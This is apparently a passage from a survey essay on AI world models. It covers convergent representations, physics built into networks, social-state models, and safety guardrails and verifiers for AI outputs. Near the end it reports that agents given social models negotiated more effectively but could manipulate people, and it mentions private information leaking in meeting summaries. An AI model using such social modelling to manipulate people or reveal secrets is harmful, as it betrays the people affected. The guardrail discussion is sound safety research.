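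To test whether predictors could use each other's representations, the researchers joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only small adapters to translate between the two halves. The table shows how often the combined predictors reached their goal in two navigation tasks.

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
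| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results suggest that the halves are largely interchangeable, although an adapter can do some of the computation itself, as a powerful probe can. In the wall task, MAE's first half was useless to the other two predictors. The researchers' explanation is that MAE plans less well there and an adapter can't supply missing information. But MAE's predictor on its own succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, so its first half must hold much of the necessary information, apparently in a form the other predictors couldn't use.

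Successful planning is limited evidence that a model is accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested whether three latent world models that solve control tasks also correctly predict how the state changes. High reward did not guarantee correct predictions, particularly when the models learned from images. Two predictors could therefore be interchangeable for finding a way through a maze even if neither has learned how objects move in general.

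### Shared data and shared architecture

Many language models learn from the same web pages, which could make their representations similar whatever those pages describe. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this by training pairs of small networks and varying how much their data and tasks overlapped. In one experiment, both networks saw the same pictures, each containing a coloured shape and a digit. In one pair, one network had to name the shape and the other the digit. In another pair, both networks had to name the shape, digit and colour.

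Models that shared more data or more tasks generally had more similar representations, and sharing both had the strongest effect. Because the picture experiment changed the labels but kept the data the same, it is especially useful support for the argument of Huh and colleagues that common tasks push networks towards a common representation. The results on data support the rival explanation, that shared data makes representations similar. The two explanations are compatible, since real models share both data and tasks.

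The scientific models show the influence of data and architecture more clearly. On familiar materials, models with different architectures trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different data. On the unfamiliar molecules, models grouped by architecture. This makes sense if a network relies on what it has learned where its data are informative and on tendencies built into its architecture elsewhere. If so, similarity on familiar inputs is weak evidence that models have found a general law, because they may just have learned the same examples.

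Networks trained on shared data may form a shared model of reality, since the data could agree simply because they describe one world. But shared data don't require such a model. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) traces the similarity between sentences and their translations to the grammar that generates them. In the theory, languages share upper-level rules and differ in lower-level ones. Networks could learn that common structure from sentences alone, even if the sentences described nothing.

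Brains are a useful comparison because their architecture is very different from that of AI models. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies. Most of these fit a linear map from a model's activations to a person's brain activity and test how well it predicts that activity. Larger models generally predict better, which the review cites as support for the Platonic hypothesis. But larger models also give the map more inputs, which can improve the fit by itself. One of the reviewed studies, by Lin and others, compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same size. Once the researchers controlled for the number of units, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

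### What a representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a philosophical objection to the idea that similar networks must represent the same reality. The objection comes from Jerry Fodor's work on how thoughts get their content. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, whenever her eyes receive the pattern of light that dogs reflect, and sometimes when she sees a horse in poor light. The correlations alone don't determine whether the state means "dog", "dog-like pattern of light" or "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it means the last of these, she hasn't made a mistake about the horse.

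A similarity score has the same limitation. One network's activations might encode whether a container is transparent, and another's might encode whether a person in the story can see inside it. In stories where the lights are on and everyone's eyes are open, these always go together, so the two networks could get a perfect similarity score. Their activations would differ if Mara walked into a dark room, where she couldn't see inside a transparent container.

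Landau and Keren look for a solution in theories that tie content to function. In the classical version, a state represents whatever it evolved to help the organism respond to. This seems to exclude artificial systems. It also has trouble with Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created accidentally by lightning, because Swampman has no evolutionary history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to arise from learning and feedback as well, so the states of a trained network could also represent things. To establish what the network represents, researchers would have to identify the internal state, show how it contributes to success and failure, and trace how later parts of the network use it.

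The objection is strong against the claim that convergence reveals the structure of reality but, as Landau and Keren recognise, weaker against the more modest claim that networks approach a shared statistical model of their observations. They also cite the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as a sign that Fodor's problem has practical consequences. But calibration addresses a different problem by removing agreement that arises by chance, and Fodor's problem would remain even if two networks agreed completely.

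Their standard is demanding but possible to meet, and the edits to single squares in Othello-GPT come close. Murphy and Brostow's elephant experiment provides similar evidence about a concept that two models share. Comparing activations cannot provide this kind of evidence by itself.

### Social content

The closest comparison for social content concerns emotions. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) gave 12 small language models passages describing people in 21 emotional states, including a neutral one. Jeong averaged each model's activations for each state and measured which states the model represented similarly. These patterns of similarity correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 across five model families. The base version of another model, Gemma-3 1B, correlated at only about 0.20 with the rest, probably because its activations all pointed in nearly the same direction,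 which makes this measure unreliable.

Correlations can be high even if models don't understand emotions in detail. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that three language models arrange emotions much as psychologists do, by how pleasant they are and how aroused a person feels. Two models that had learned little more than these two dimensions would agree that "happy" is closer to "hopeful" than to "hostile".

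In Jeong's checks on the method, the pattern obtained when Mistral 7B read about emotions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the pattern obtained when it wrote about them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.36. Details of the procedure, such as the choice of layer and the number of prompts, also had large effects, so these numbers don't prove that the models have separate representations for reading and writing. But they show that two procedures can produce very different patterns in the same model, even though a single procedure can produce closely matching patterns in different models.

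No published study appears to have compared how different models represent beliefs, norms or common ground in a similar way. Work on belief gives some reason to doubt that models use such representations alike. For example, when Zhu and colleagues steered models towards false belief, Mistral-7B improved far more than DeepSeek-7B. A direct test could use stories in which lids, lights and sight lines determine what each person knows. Researchers would find the direction for "Mara can see the keys" in one model, rotate it into another, and check whether the second model changed its answer about where Mara thinks the keys are.

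## Evidence from systems with physics built in

The comparison of models on unfamiliar molecules suggested that a network's architecture matters most when inputs differ from its training data, so some researchers specify part of the physics in advance. They can build it into the architecture, add a penalty for violating it to the training objective, use a simulator for part of the computation, or make the network represent the world as objects.

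### Gravity from one solar system

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on 10 million simulated solar systems did not learn Newton's law of gravitation. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered the law from 30 years of data on our own solar system, but they built much of Newton's mechanics into their model. The data covered the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all.

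For each pair of bodies, a neural network takes the displacement between them and two adjustable numbers, one per body, and outputs a force. The second body automatically gets an equal force in the opposite direction, which is Newton's third law. The program then adds up the forces on each body and divides by that body's number $v_i$ to get its acceleration, which is Newton's second law:

$$\vec a_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i}\vec F_{ij}, \qquad \vec F_{ij} = -\vec F_{ji}$$

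The researchers supplied no masses except the sun's, which they set to 1 to fix the scale. But $v_i$ acts as a mass in this equation, so training pushes it towards the true mass. The network also receives only displacements, so its predictions can't depend on where in space the solar system is. The researchers rotated the whole system at random at every training step to help the network learn to treat all directions alike.

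The trained network predicted orbits well for a few months before its predictions drifted. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the network's forces, and Newton's law scored best among more than 100 million candidate formulas. The formula predicted orbits better than the network did. When the team replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect others, such as small moons, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration and shows only in its pull on its neighbours.

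The comparison with Vafa's network isn't controlled, because Lemos's network trained on accelerations and the masses in its data never changed. Its built-in assumptions also gave it far more help than Liu and colleagues gave their orbit network by limiting it to two positions. It only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was only possible because of the laws and symmetries they had assumed.

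### One energy function

A more general approach is to build in the conservation of energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to output a single number $H$, which behaves like the total energy, for any position $q$ and momentum $p$. The rates of change then follow from Hamilton's equations:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

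For a weight on a frictionless spring, with mass and stiffness both 1, the energy is $H = (q^2+p^2)/2$, where $q$ is the weight's displacement from rest and $p$ is its momentum. Hamilton's equations give $dq/dt = p$ and $dp/dt = -q$, so $dH/dt = q \cdot p + p \cdot (-q) = 0$ and the energy stays constant.

An ordinary network predicts the two rates separately and may get one slightly wrong, for instance by predicting $dp/dt = -q - 0.01p$ instead of $dp/dt = -q$. The simulated spring then loses about 6 per cent of its energy in every oscillation and nearly half of it in ten. A Hamiltonian network can't produce this error, because no function $H$ gives that pair of rates. Its two predictions come from one function, so in this narrow sense it is integrated by design.

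Greydanus and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on several small systems. In the table, test error measures how inaccurate individual predicted rates of change are, and energy error measures how far the energy drifts over a long simulated path. All values are in thousandths.

| System | Test error, ordinary | Test error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
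|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |

On the ideal systems, the constraint made almost no difference to single predictions but kept long simulations stable. The improvement in stability was dramatic for the spring and much smaller for the pendulum. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation for Symplectic Learning* (2025) reran the pendulum experiment and found similar results, with an energy error of 28.8 with the constraint and 41.2 without it. The test error was slightly worse with the constraint.

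The real pendulum had a little friction, and the Hamiltonian network's test error on it was nearly three times as high. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, since a network that must conserve a quantity can't represent a swing that dies away. If a pendulum loses 6 per cent of its energy per swing, it will have lost nearly half after ten swings, and a model that conserves energy will miss that loss however much data it trains on. The size of the effect is uncertain, because all the data came from one recording, and the last fifth of it served as the test.

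### Which part of the physics helps

Hamiltonian networks have several built-in assumptions, and conservation of energy may not be the one that matters. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) separated these assumptions in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. They first compared the error in each network's simulated path with its violation of energy conservation. Hamiltonian networks usually followed the true path more closely, but for the same path error, they conserved the true energy no better than unconstrained networks.

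A Hamiltonian network conserves its own learned energy, $H$, but training only matches the slopes of $H$ to the data. Small errors in slope can add up to large errors in the value of $H$, so the learned energy may differ considerably from the real one. This doesn't contradict the spring result, because Greydanus and colleagues compared networks whose errors were equal on single steps, not over whole paths.

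A much weaker assumption helped most, namely that position changes at the rate given by velocity, which leaves the network only the acceleration to learn. Adding this assumption to an unconstrained network made it perform as well as Hamiltonian networks on many systems. It still did worse on chains of pendulums described by their angles, apparently because the formula for such a chain's energy is far simpler than the formulas for its accelerations.

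The weaker rule also holds when there is friction. On pendulums with drag, plain Hamiltonian networks fit the data poorly, while the network with the velocity rule nearly matched a Hamiltonian network with an extra term for outside forces. Gruver and colleagues then tried simulated walking and hopping robots, which have motors and hit the ground. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than unconstrained ones on every robot tested. These networks could in principle have learned the motion, but the constraint made it very hard to fit even the training data.

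Later designs keep the energy function $H$ and try to make it more accurate. In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) point out that an ordinary network tends to smooth over the fine detail of $H$. Their model builds the energy from small interaction laws reused across the system, and it generalised more reliably to energy levels not in the training data. This suggests that more structure can help outside the training range if it matches how the system is put together.

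### Penalties in the training objective

A designer who doesn't want to change the architecture can penalise the network for breaking a law. Physics-informed neural networks, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced in 2019, work this way. Suppose a quantity $u$ starts at 1 and decays according to $du/dt = -u$. The network learns $u(t)$ by minimising

$$L = (u(0)-1)^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \left(\frac{du}{dt}+u\right)^2$$

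where the average runs over chosen moments and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the law. The correct solution, $e^{-t}$, makes both terms zero. But $u = 0$ also obeys the law perfectly and is wrong only at the start. A network can therefore begin near 1, drop quickly to 0 and stay there, which breaks the law only during the drop. If few of the chosen moments fall in that interval, the penalty is small.

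Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2021) documented failures of this general kind in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. Their networks failed on simple equations, such as one for a pattern carried along by a sufficiently fast current. The networks could represent the solution, but the penalty made it very hard to find in training. Training first on a slow current and gradually speeding it up reduced the error by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

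Penalties for breaking a symmetry have had mixed results. A network is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

If a molecule turns by 90 degrees, the predicted forces on its atoms must turn by 90 degrees too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained a network without this rule built in to predict the forces, and penalised its errors on five randomly rotated copies of every molecule. Training with the copies took about six times as much computation, and the error fell no faster with extra computation than it did without them. By their formula, a network trained with the penalty has an error about 1.3 times as high as one trained without it, for the same amount of computation.

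*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) had more success with an objective that makes both the network's internal representation and its output respond consistently to rotation. The network trained this way had an average force error of 255 units, compared with 600 for the same kind of network trained on rotated copies. Its advantage in predicting energies disappeared as the training set grew. Gruver and colleagues also tried penalizing departures from Hamiltonian structure, but this gave no real benefit on long simulations.

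### Simulators and objects

A designer can have an ordinary program compute the physics instead of training a network to do it. In TossingBot (Zeng et al., 2019), a robot that throws objects into boxes, a ballistics formula gives the throwing speed. A network then uses images of the object to correct that speed for factors the formula leaves out, such as air resistance or an awkward grip. In PhysGen (2024), a rigid-body simulator calculates how the objects in a photograph move, and a video generator turns the result into realistic frames. This removes one source of error in generated video, since the generator no longer has to work out how the objects move. But a person or another network still has to estimate the masses, shapes and friction, and the simulator will produce motion consistent with those estimates even if they are wrong.

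In molecular simulation, the part constrained by physics can also be a network. Computing forces directly with a network is two to three times faster than deriving them from an energy function, but the direct forces may not conserve energy. One scheme uses the direct forces for most time steps and regularly corrects them with forces derived from the energy function.

Another kind of constraint comes from research on infants, who seem to expect very early that objects persist, stay in one piece and don't pass through each other. Piloto and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, drew on this idea to build PLATO, a system that receives videos in which every object is already outlined, gives each object its own internal code, and predicts how the codes will change. After PLATO was trained on the equivalent of 28 hours of video, its prediction errors rose when objects vanished or passed through one another.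 Comparable networks without separate codes for objects were much worse at distinguishing these impossible events from possible ones.

That is strong evidence that representing objects separately reduces the data a model needs, though some of the benefit came from the outlines, because finding the objects is a large part of the problem. The constraint is also not strictly necessary, since V-JEPA and the network that Aw and colleagues trained on children's videos both learned a good deal about objects without a built-in concept of an object.

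### The argument from scale

The best-known argument against building physics into AI systems comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods with more computation eventually overtake them. His argument applies even to true constraints, not only to those that friction makes false, because a large enough network could learn the true ones and might find something better along the way.

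The developers of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, did not build rotational symmetry into its design and trained it on rotated copies instead. They did this even though molecules seem an ideal case for built-in symmetry, since the laws of chemistry don't depend on which way a molecule faces. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) note in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* that few people had systematically tested whether such symmetry stops being useful as systems grow.

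They tested it with simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. One transformer had symmetry under rotation, reflection and shifts in position built in, and the other did not. With few training scenes, the symmetric transformer did much better, but rotated copies closed this gap if the ordinary transformer could train on them for thousands of passes. With practically unlimited data, the symmetric transformer's error was still about half as large for the same computation. The fitted curves, where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, were

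$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{symmetric}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The ordinary transformer starts out worse but has the slightly larger exponent, so it catches up very slowly. Its error is about 2.3 times the symmetric transformer's at $10^{16}$ operations and 1.8 times at $10^{19}$, the largest budget tested. If extrapolated, the curves cross at around $10^{27}$ operations, about a hundred times the computation that Brehmer and colleagues cite for the largest language models of the time. But the uncertainty in the two exponents is larger than the difference between them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the curves ever cross. Measuring computation in operations also favors the symmetric transformer, which used the hardware less efficiently.

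Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. The symmetric networks improved faster as computation grew, so their lead widened, a result more favourable to built-in symmetry. The last column gives the share of the error that remains after a tenfold increase in computation.

| Network | Symmetry | Exponent | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Not built in | 0.142 | 72% |
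| EGNN | Built in, simple vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Built in, detailed geometry | 0.403 | 40% |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the model to discover, but their data support a narrower claim. All three of the lower networks have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents differ from one another far more than EGNN's differs from the plain network's. Most of eSEN's advantage must therefore come from something other than this symmetry, presumably its richer description of geometry. The plain network was also fairly weak, since it got worse when they added layers.

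Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) made the strongest case against building rotational symmetry into a network in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. Their 730-million-parameter network, PET, learns the symmetry from data. It scored 0.924 on a benchmark for finding stable crystals, against 0.925 for eSEN, and was the best of the five models compared at predicting a property that depends on atomic vibrations. PET needed more passes through the data than networks with the symmetry built in, but each pass took less computation.

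PET still has a good deal of physics built in. Its output doesn't change if the whole structure moves or the atoms are renumbered, and its best version derives forces from an energy function. Bigi and colleagues found that networks that predict forces directly often performed worse in practice than those that derive them from energy, even when their test errors were as low, and they recommend direct forces mainly as a first stage of training. Their results are evidence against building in one particular symmetry, but they give little support to the idea of a network that learns all its physics from scratch.

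### What a network can learn, and how well it holds

Bigi and colleagues also estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry at a resolution of about 0.1 ångström, a small fraction of an atom's width.

| Transformation | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift of a repeating cell 10 ångström wide | about 1,000,000 |
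| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | more than $10^{32}$ |

This explains current designs fairly well. Nearly every model has reordering and shifts built in, but rotation is easy enough to learn that designers disagree about whether to build it in. The estimate for rotation is also pessimistic, because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms facing different ways.

Learned symmetry is only approximate, though. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error from random rotated copies shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores models on how exactly they respect rotation. Models with the symmetry built in score above 0.98, while PET and other unconstrained models score close to zero. The test must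 be very strict, given how accurate PET is otherwise, but small violations can still change a result. A common method lets a crystal's atoms settle wherever the forces push them. When Bigi and colleagues did this with PET, starting from an unstable, perfectly symmetrical form of titanium, tiny errors pushed the atoms into a quite different structure. A model with exact symmetry would have left the atoms in place, because the forces in the starting structure balance exactly.

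Neither answer is clearly wrong. The symmetrical form is unstable at low temperature, so PET's errors led it to a more stable one, but a researcher who wanted to study the original form would have lost it without asking for the change. Bigi and colleagues recommend averaging predictions over several rotations or restoring the symmetry by hand.

The larger worry is that learned symmetries may not hold outside the training range. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that image models learn symmetries better as they grow and train on more data, and that scale helped more than a popular change in architecture did. But the models respected the symmetries less on test images than on training images, and less still on unfamiliar kinds of image. A built-in symmetry holds for every input, but it guarantees only that a model's answers about a rotated scene agree with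 its answers about the original, and both can be wrong.

### Exact laws and convenient approximations

A built-in constraint is safe if it is exactly true of everything the model will meet and the model's input includes everything that the physical law behind it refers to. The laws of physics are the same in every direction, but objects in a room fall toward the floor. If a designer builds in rotational symmetry and leaves gravity out of the input, the model cannot predict which way a cup will fall. Brehmer and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotating it along with the scene.

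| Constraint | When it holds | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Location doesn't matter | Always, if the input includes all relevant surroundings | The input leaves out a nearby wall |
| Direction doesn't matter | Always, if gravity and other outside influences rotate too | The input leaves out which way is down |
| Identical atoms are interchangeable | Always | Never |
| Energy stays constant | In an isolated system, if the model counts every form of energy | There is friction or a motor |
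| Objects are rigid | Approximately, for hard objects | Ropes, cushions, anything that breaks |

Brehmer and colleagues built rigidity into both of their transformers, which give every object one shift and one rotation so that its parts can't move relative to one another. This improved predictions substantially in a simulator where all objects are rigid. But rigidity is an approximation, and a household robot with the same constraint would have trouble with soft objects such as towels.

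More data doesn't fix such errors, whereas an unconstrained network can at least learn that pendulums slow down. This is a reason to build in only the weakest assumption that works. Gruver's networks got most of the benefit that had seemed to come from conserving energy from the rule that velocity is the rate at which position changes. That rule still holds when Tom pushes the drawer shut and the drawer stops.

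## Proposals to build in social constraints and join them to physics

The laws of motion describe how a drawer moves when Tom pushes it, but not why he pushes it. To predict that he will push it, a system needs some account of what he wants and believes. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argued that machines should bring both kinds of knowledge to a new task. They called it "start-up software" because children have it very early. It includes intuitive physics, the expectations about objects that inspired PLATO, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs.

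Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network that learned from the screen and the score played for the equivalent of 924 hours but reached less than 10 per cent of the level of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched or beat the professional's score after at most 20 minutes of practice. Lake's team think people learn so fast partly because they can see what the player's character is trying to reach or avoid, which shows them which objects are good. People can also take on a new goal at once, such as beating a friend only narrowly, so as not to embarrass her.

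The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from intuitive psychology, since adults also bring years of experience with other games and tasks. Lake and colleagues accept this and reply that people never start from scratch, which is their point. They also leave open whether the start-up software is inborn or learned, so a network that learned intuitive psychology from earlier training would satisfy them even if no designer built it in.

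### What "built in" can mean

Later proposals go further, but they don't all want to build in the same thing.

| What the designer builds in | Example | What the designer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of beliefs and relations | An entry for where each person thinks the keys are | That people have beliefs, which can be false |
| A fixed rule of conduct | Never tell anyone where Mara's keys are without her permission | How the system ought to behave |
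| A separate check on a learned model | A network predicts what Mara will do, and another program blocks plans that could harm her | What counts as harm, and how far to trust the prediction |

Building in a representation of beliefs requires the designer to assume very little. It doesn't make a system considerate, because a thief needs to know where Mara thinks her keys are as much as a friend does.

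People can break rules of conduct, unlike the physical constraints that researchers have built into networks, such as the conservation of energy. If a designer built "cars stop at red" into a traffic model as if it were a law of physics, the model could never predict the dangerous drivers who run red lights. The same rule might be sensible as a limit on what a self-driving car itself may do.

### One model for cars and drivers

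Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on representation in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*. They argue that a model of urban traffic will fail if it covers only vehicle motion and leaves out drivers' stress and respect for norms. Physics determines a car's stopping distance, but whether the driver brakes at an amber light may depend on how late she is and what she expects the driver behind her to do.

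They propose three principles, abstraction, contingent causality and entanglement, which they call ACE. Abstraction means that a model has to represent beliefs, trust and norms at several levels, from one driver's irritation to a city's driving customs, because they have no natural units and vary widely between people. Contingent causality means that causes in social life depend on context and change over time. A promise often increases trust, for example, but the effect depends on the culture, the history between the two people and whether the promise seems sincere. A traffic jam is an example of entanglement. The jam raises stress, and stressed drivers may leave smaller gaps, which can make the jam worse.

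In their framework, the state of the world combines four kinds of component:

$$S = S_{\text{phy}}^{\text{env}} \times \prod_{i} S_{\text{phy}}^{i} \times \prod_{i} S_{\text{soc}}^{i} \times \prod_{i \neq j} S_{\text{soc}}^{ij}$$

The components are the physical surroundings, each agent's physical state, each agent's beliefs and goals, and each agent's relation to every other agent. Modeling Mara, Tom and their room takes seven components. Modeling twenty drivers on a road takes 421, of which 380 are relations, so a practical model would have to ignore most of the relations.

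A transition function $T(s' \mid s)$ then predicts the next state from the present one. Zhang's team suggest building it from modules that exchange information in both directions, and insist that it can't consist of a physical rule and a social rule that run separately.

The framework has an unresolved problem with time. The function $T$ depends only on the present state, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that social changes can depend on events from long ago. A broken promise, for example, may still matter ten years later. The model could store such events as part of each person's present state, but then somebody has to decide which parts of the past to keep.

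Their other main example is a robot that cares for elderly people. It notices that a man's hand is trembling, infers that he is anxious, and expects that he may drop his cup. If the robot moves abruptly, it could make him more anxious. The example is a good argument for joining the two kinds of prediction, but it also shows how hard the link is to learn, since a tremor can also be a symptom of Parkinson's disease.

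Zhang and colleagues' position paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, contains no experiments. They do suggest a suitable test, asking a model counterfactual questions such as how a crowd's movement would change if its anxiety rose. Until somebody runs such tests, their claim that traffic models need to represent stress is only plausible. A planner estimating how many cars will cross a bridge each hour may need only the average behaviour of drivers.

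### A written record of who knows what

*Social World Models*, by Zhou and others, has the most experimental support of these proposals and builds in the least. A language model reads a story and fills in a form for each moment, recording the state of the world, what each person observes and does, and any thoughts and feelings that others can't see. A second model then uses the story and the completed form to answer questions. For Mara's keys, the form might look like this:

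| Moment | State | Mara observes | Tom observes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keys in the drawer | Keys in the drawer | Keys in the drawer | Mara leaves |
| 2 | Keys in the drawer | Nothing in the room | Keys in the drawer | Tom moves the keys to the box, and Mara returns |
| 3 | Keys in the closed box | A closed box | Keys in the box | None |

If the box is transparent, Mara's last entry should be "keys in the box". The model that fills in the form has to infer what she can see, because the form has a place for her beliefs but no rule for deriving them from the physical scene. For one benchmark, the researchers added one such rule by hand, an instruction that people don't know what is in a container until they look inside.

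They tested seven models on five benchmarks and used OpenAI's o3 to fill in the forms. The models reasoned step by step with and without the form, and did better with it in 30 of 35 comparisons.

| Benchmark | Average score without the form | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 87.3% | 92.5% |
| ParaToMi | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| HiToM | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| FANToM | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| MMToM-QA | 57.0% | 59.8% |

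The gain on HiToM is small enough to be due to chance. The paper's headline improvement of 51 per cent on FANToM is relative and applies to one model, o1, whose score rose from 41.5 to 62.3 per cent.

Part of the benefit may come from o3's help, since o3 was better than most of the other models at these tasks. When o3 used its own forms, its scores fell slightly on ToMi and HiToM and rose slightly on two other benchmarks. But its score on FANToM rose from 54.7 to 64.2 per cent, which help from a stronger model can't explain. In a test on 100 stories, a plain list with the same content worked as well as the computer-readable version.

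Another experiment suggests that recording a situation and reasoning about it are partly separate abilities. On ParaToMi, o3-mini answered questions less accurately than o1, but using forms filled in by o3-mini raised o1's score from 83.5 to 94.3 per cent, slightly more than using its own forms did. Of 64 wrong answers that o1 gave using its own forms, the researchers traced about 80 per cent to errors in the form and 8 per cent to errors in reasoning. This fits earlier evidence that models often fail theory-of-mind tests because they lose track of events.

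Zhou and colleagues also let agents use such records while they negotiate or cooperate. The agent drafts an action, a model predicts the resulting social situation, and the agent revises its draft. Over 100 simulated conversations, this raised scores for most pairings of models, by up to 18 per cent, while other pairings stayed about the same or got worse. The score measures how well an agent achieves its own goals, and the gain was larger when the two sides were competing. A better model of the other person made the agents more effective, but not necessarily better behaved. The researchers warn that people could use such abilities for manipulation.

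One of their tests comes closer to a norm of conduct. In ConfAIde, a model has to summarise a meeting without revealing private information to outsiders. The form improved the results of four of the seven models. GPT-4o rose from 57.5 to 74.0 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83.5 to 78.5. A record of who knows what can help a model keep a secret, but does not ensure that the model will withhold it.

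### A guardrail made of ordinary software

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, wants a separate component with the power to stop a network's outputs. His argument has six steps:

1. Engineers trust a device when they have a theory of it that is simple enough to predict what it will do in cases they haven't tested. The tests support the theory, and the theory covers the other cases.
2. A theory of a large network would be a list of billions of connection weights. Nobody can derive general predictions from such a list without running the network.
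3. When a network passes a test, engineers therefore learn nothing certain about any other case, however similar.
4. A network is safe only inside a guardrail that can veto its outputs and whose own behaviour engineers can prove things about.
5. The guardrail has to foresee harm, and much of the harm is social. It therefore needs a world model that includes people's beliefs and the common ground of the conversation.
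6. If the guardrail were itself a network, the same problem would return. Engineers must build it with conventional, transparent software.

To support the third step, Worden imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but any other entry could be wrong. He is right that the tests don't prove the table correct, but they do limit how often it is likely to be wrong. If the tester chose the 120 multiplications at random, she can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails on fewer than about 2.5 per cent of such multiplications. This limit doesn't apply when the cases in use differ from the tested ones, or when somebody deliberately searches for a failure. Both happen to chatbots all the time, so a weaker version of the third step still holds.

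The second step is also too strong. Researchers can't predict everything a network will do, but they can predict some of it from structures they have found inside, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board. That result also counts against Worden's claim that language models contain no facts, only patterns of words.

His guardrail would sit between the user and the language model and translate both sides' words into explicit facts. When someone says "He will come", both speakers have to know who "he" is, perhaps because Fred is the only man in sight. The guardrail would record such shared facts, compare them with the kinds of conversation it is certified for, and step in when the two don't match. It might tell a user that it can't support a conspiracy theory, or withhold part of the model's reply.

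Worden has built a computational model of how speakers keep their common ground aligned, but he reports no test of it as a guardrail. The plan also depends on conventional software that can interpret open-ended conversation, which is far harder than interpreting sentences about SHRDLU's table of toy blocks. Worden proposes to start small and block whatever the guardrail can't interpret, which at first would mean blocking most of what people say to a chatbot.

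He also suggests a system that designs ordinary programs along with proofs that they work. A simple checker would accept or reject each proof, so it wouldn't matter that a network had written it. This approach wouldn't require understanding every conversation, but somebody would still have to state what the program must not do to people.

### Proving safety when people are involved

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier proves that the system will avoid them or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Without the world model, the verifier could check the system's output, such as medical advice, but not what happens to the patient who follows it.

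Unlike Worden, they allow parts of this apparatus to be neural networks. A machine can learn the world model, preferably in a form that experts can inspect, and a specification written in formal logic can use a neural network to recognise human concepts. They also accept weaker models for the social world than for sensors and motors.

They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. Their solution is to give the model a set $H$ of things people might do, without saying how likely each one is. The verifier then has to show that a plan is safe for all of them:

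$$\max_{h \in H} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}, h) \le p$$

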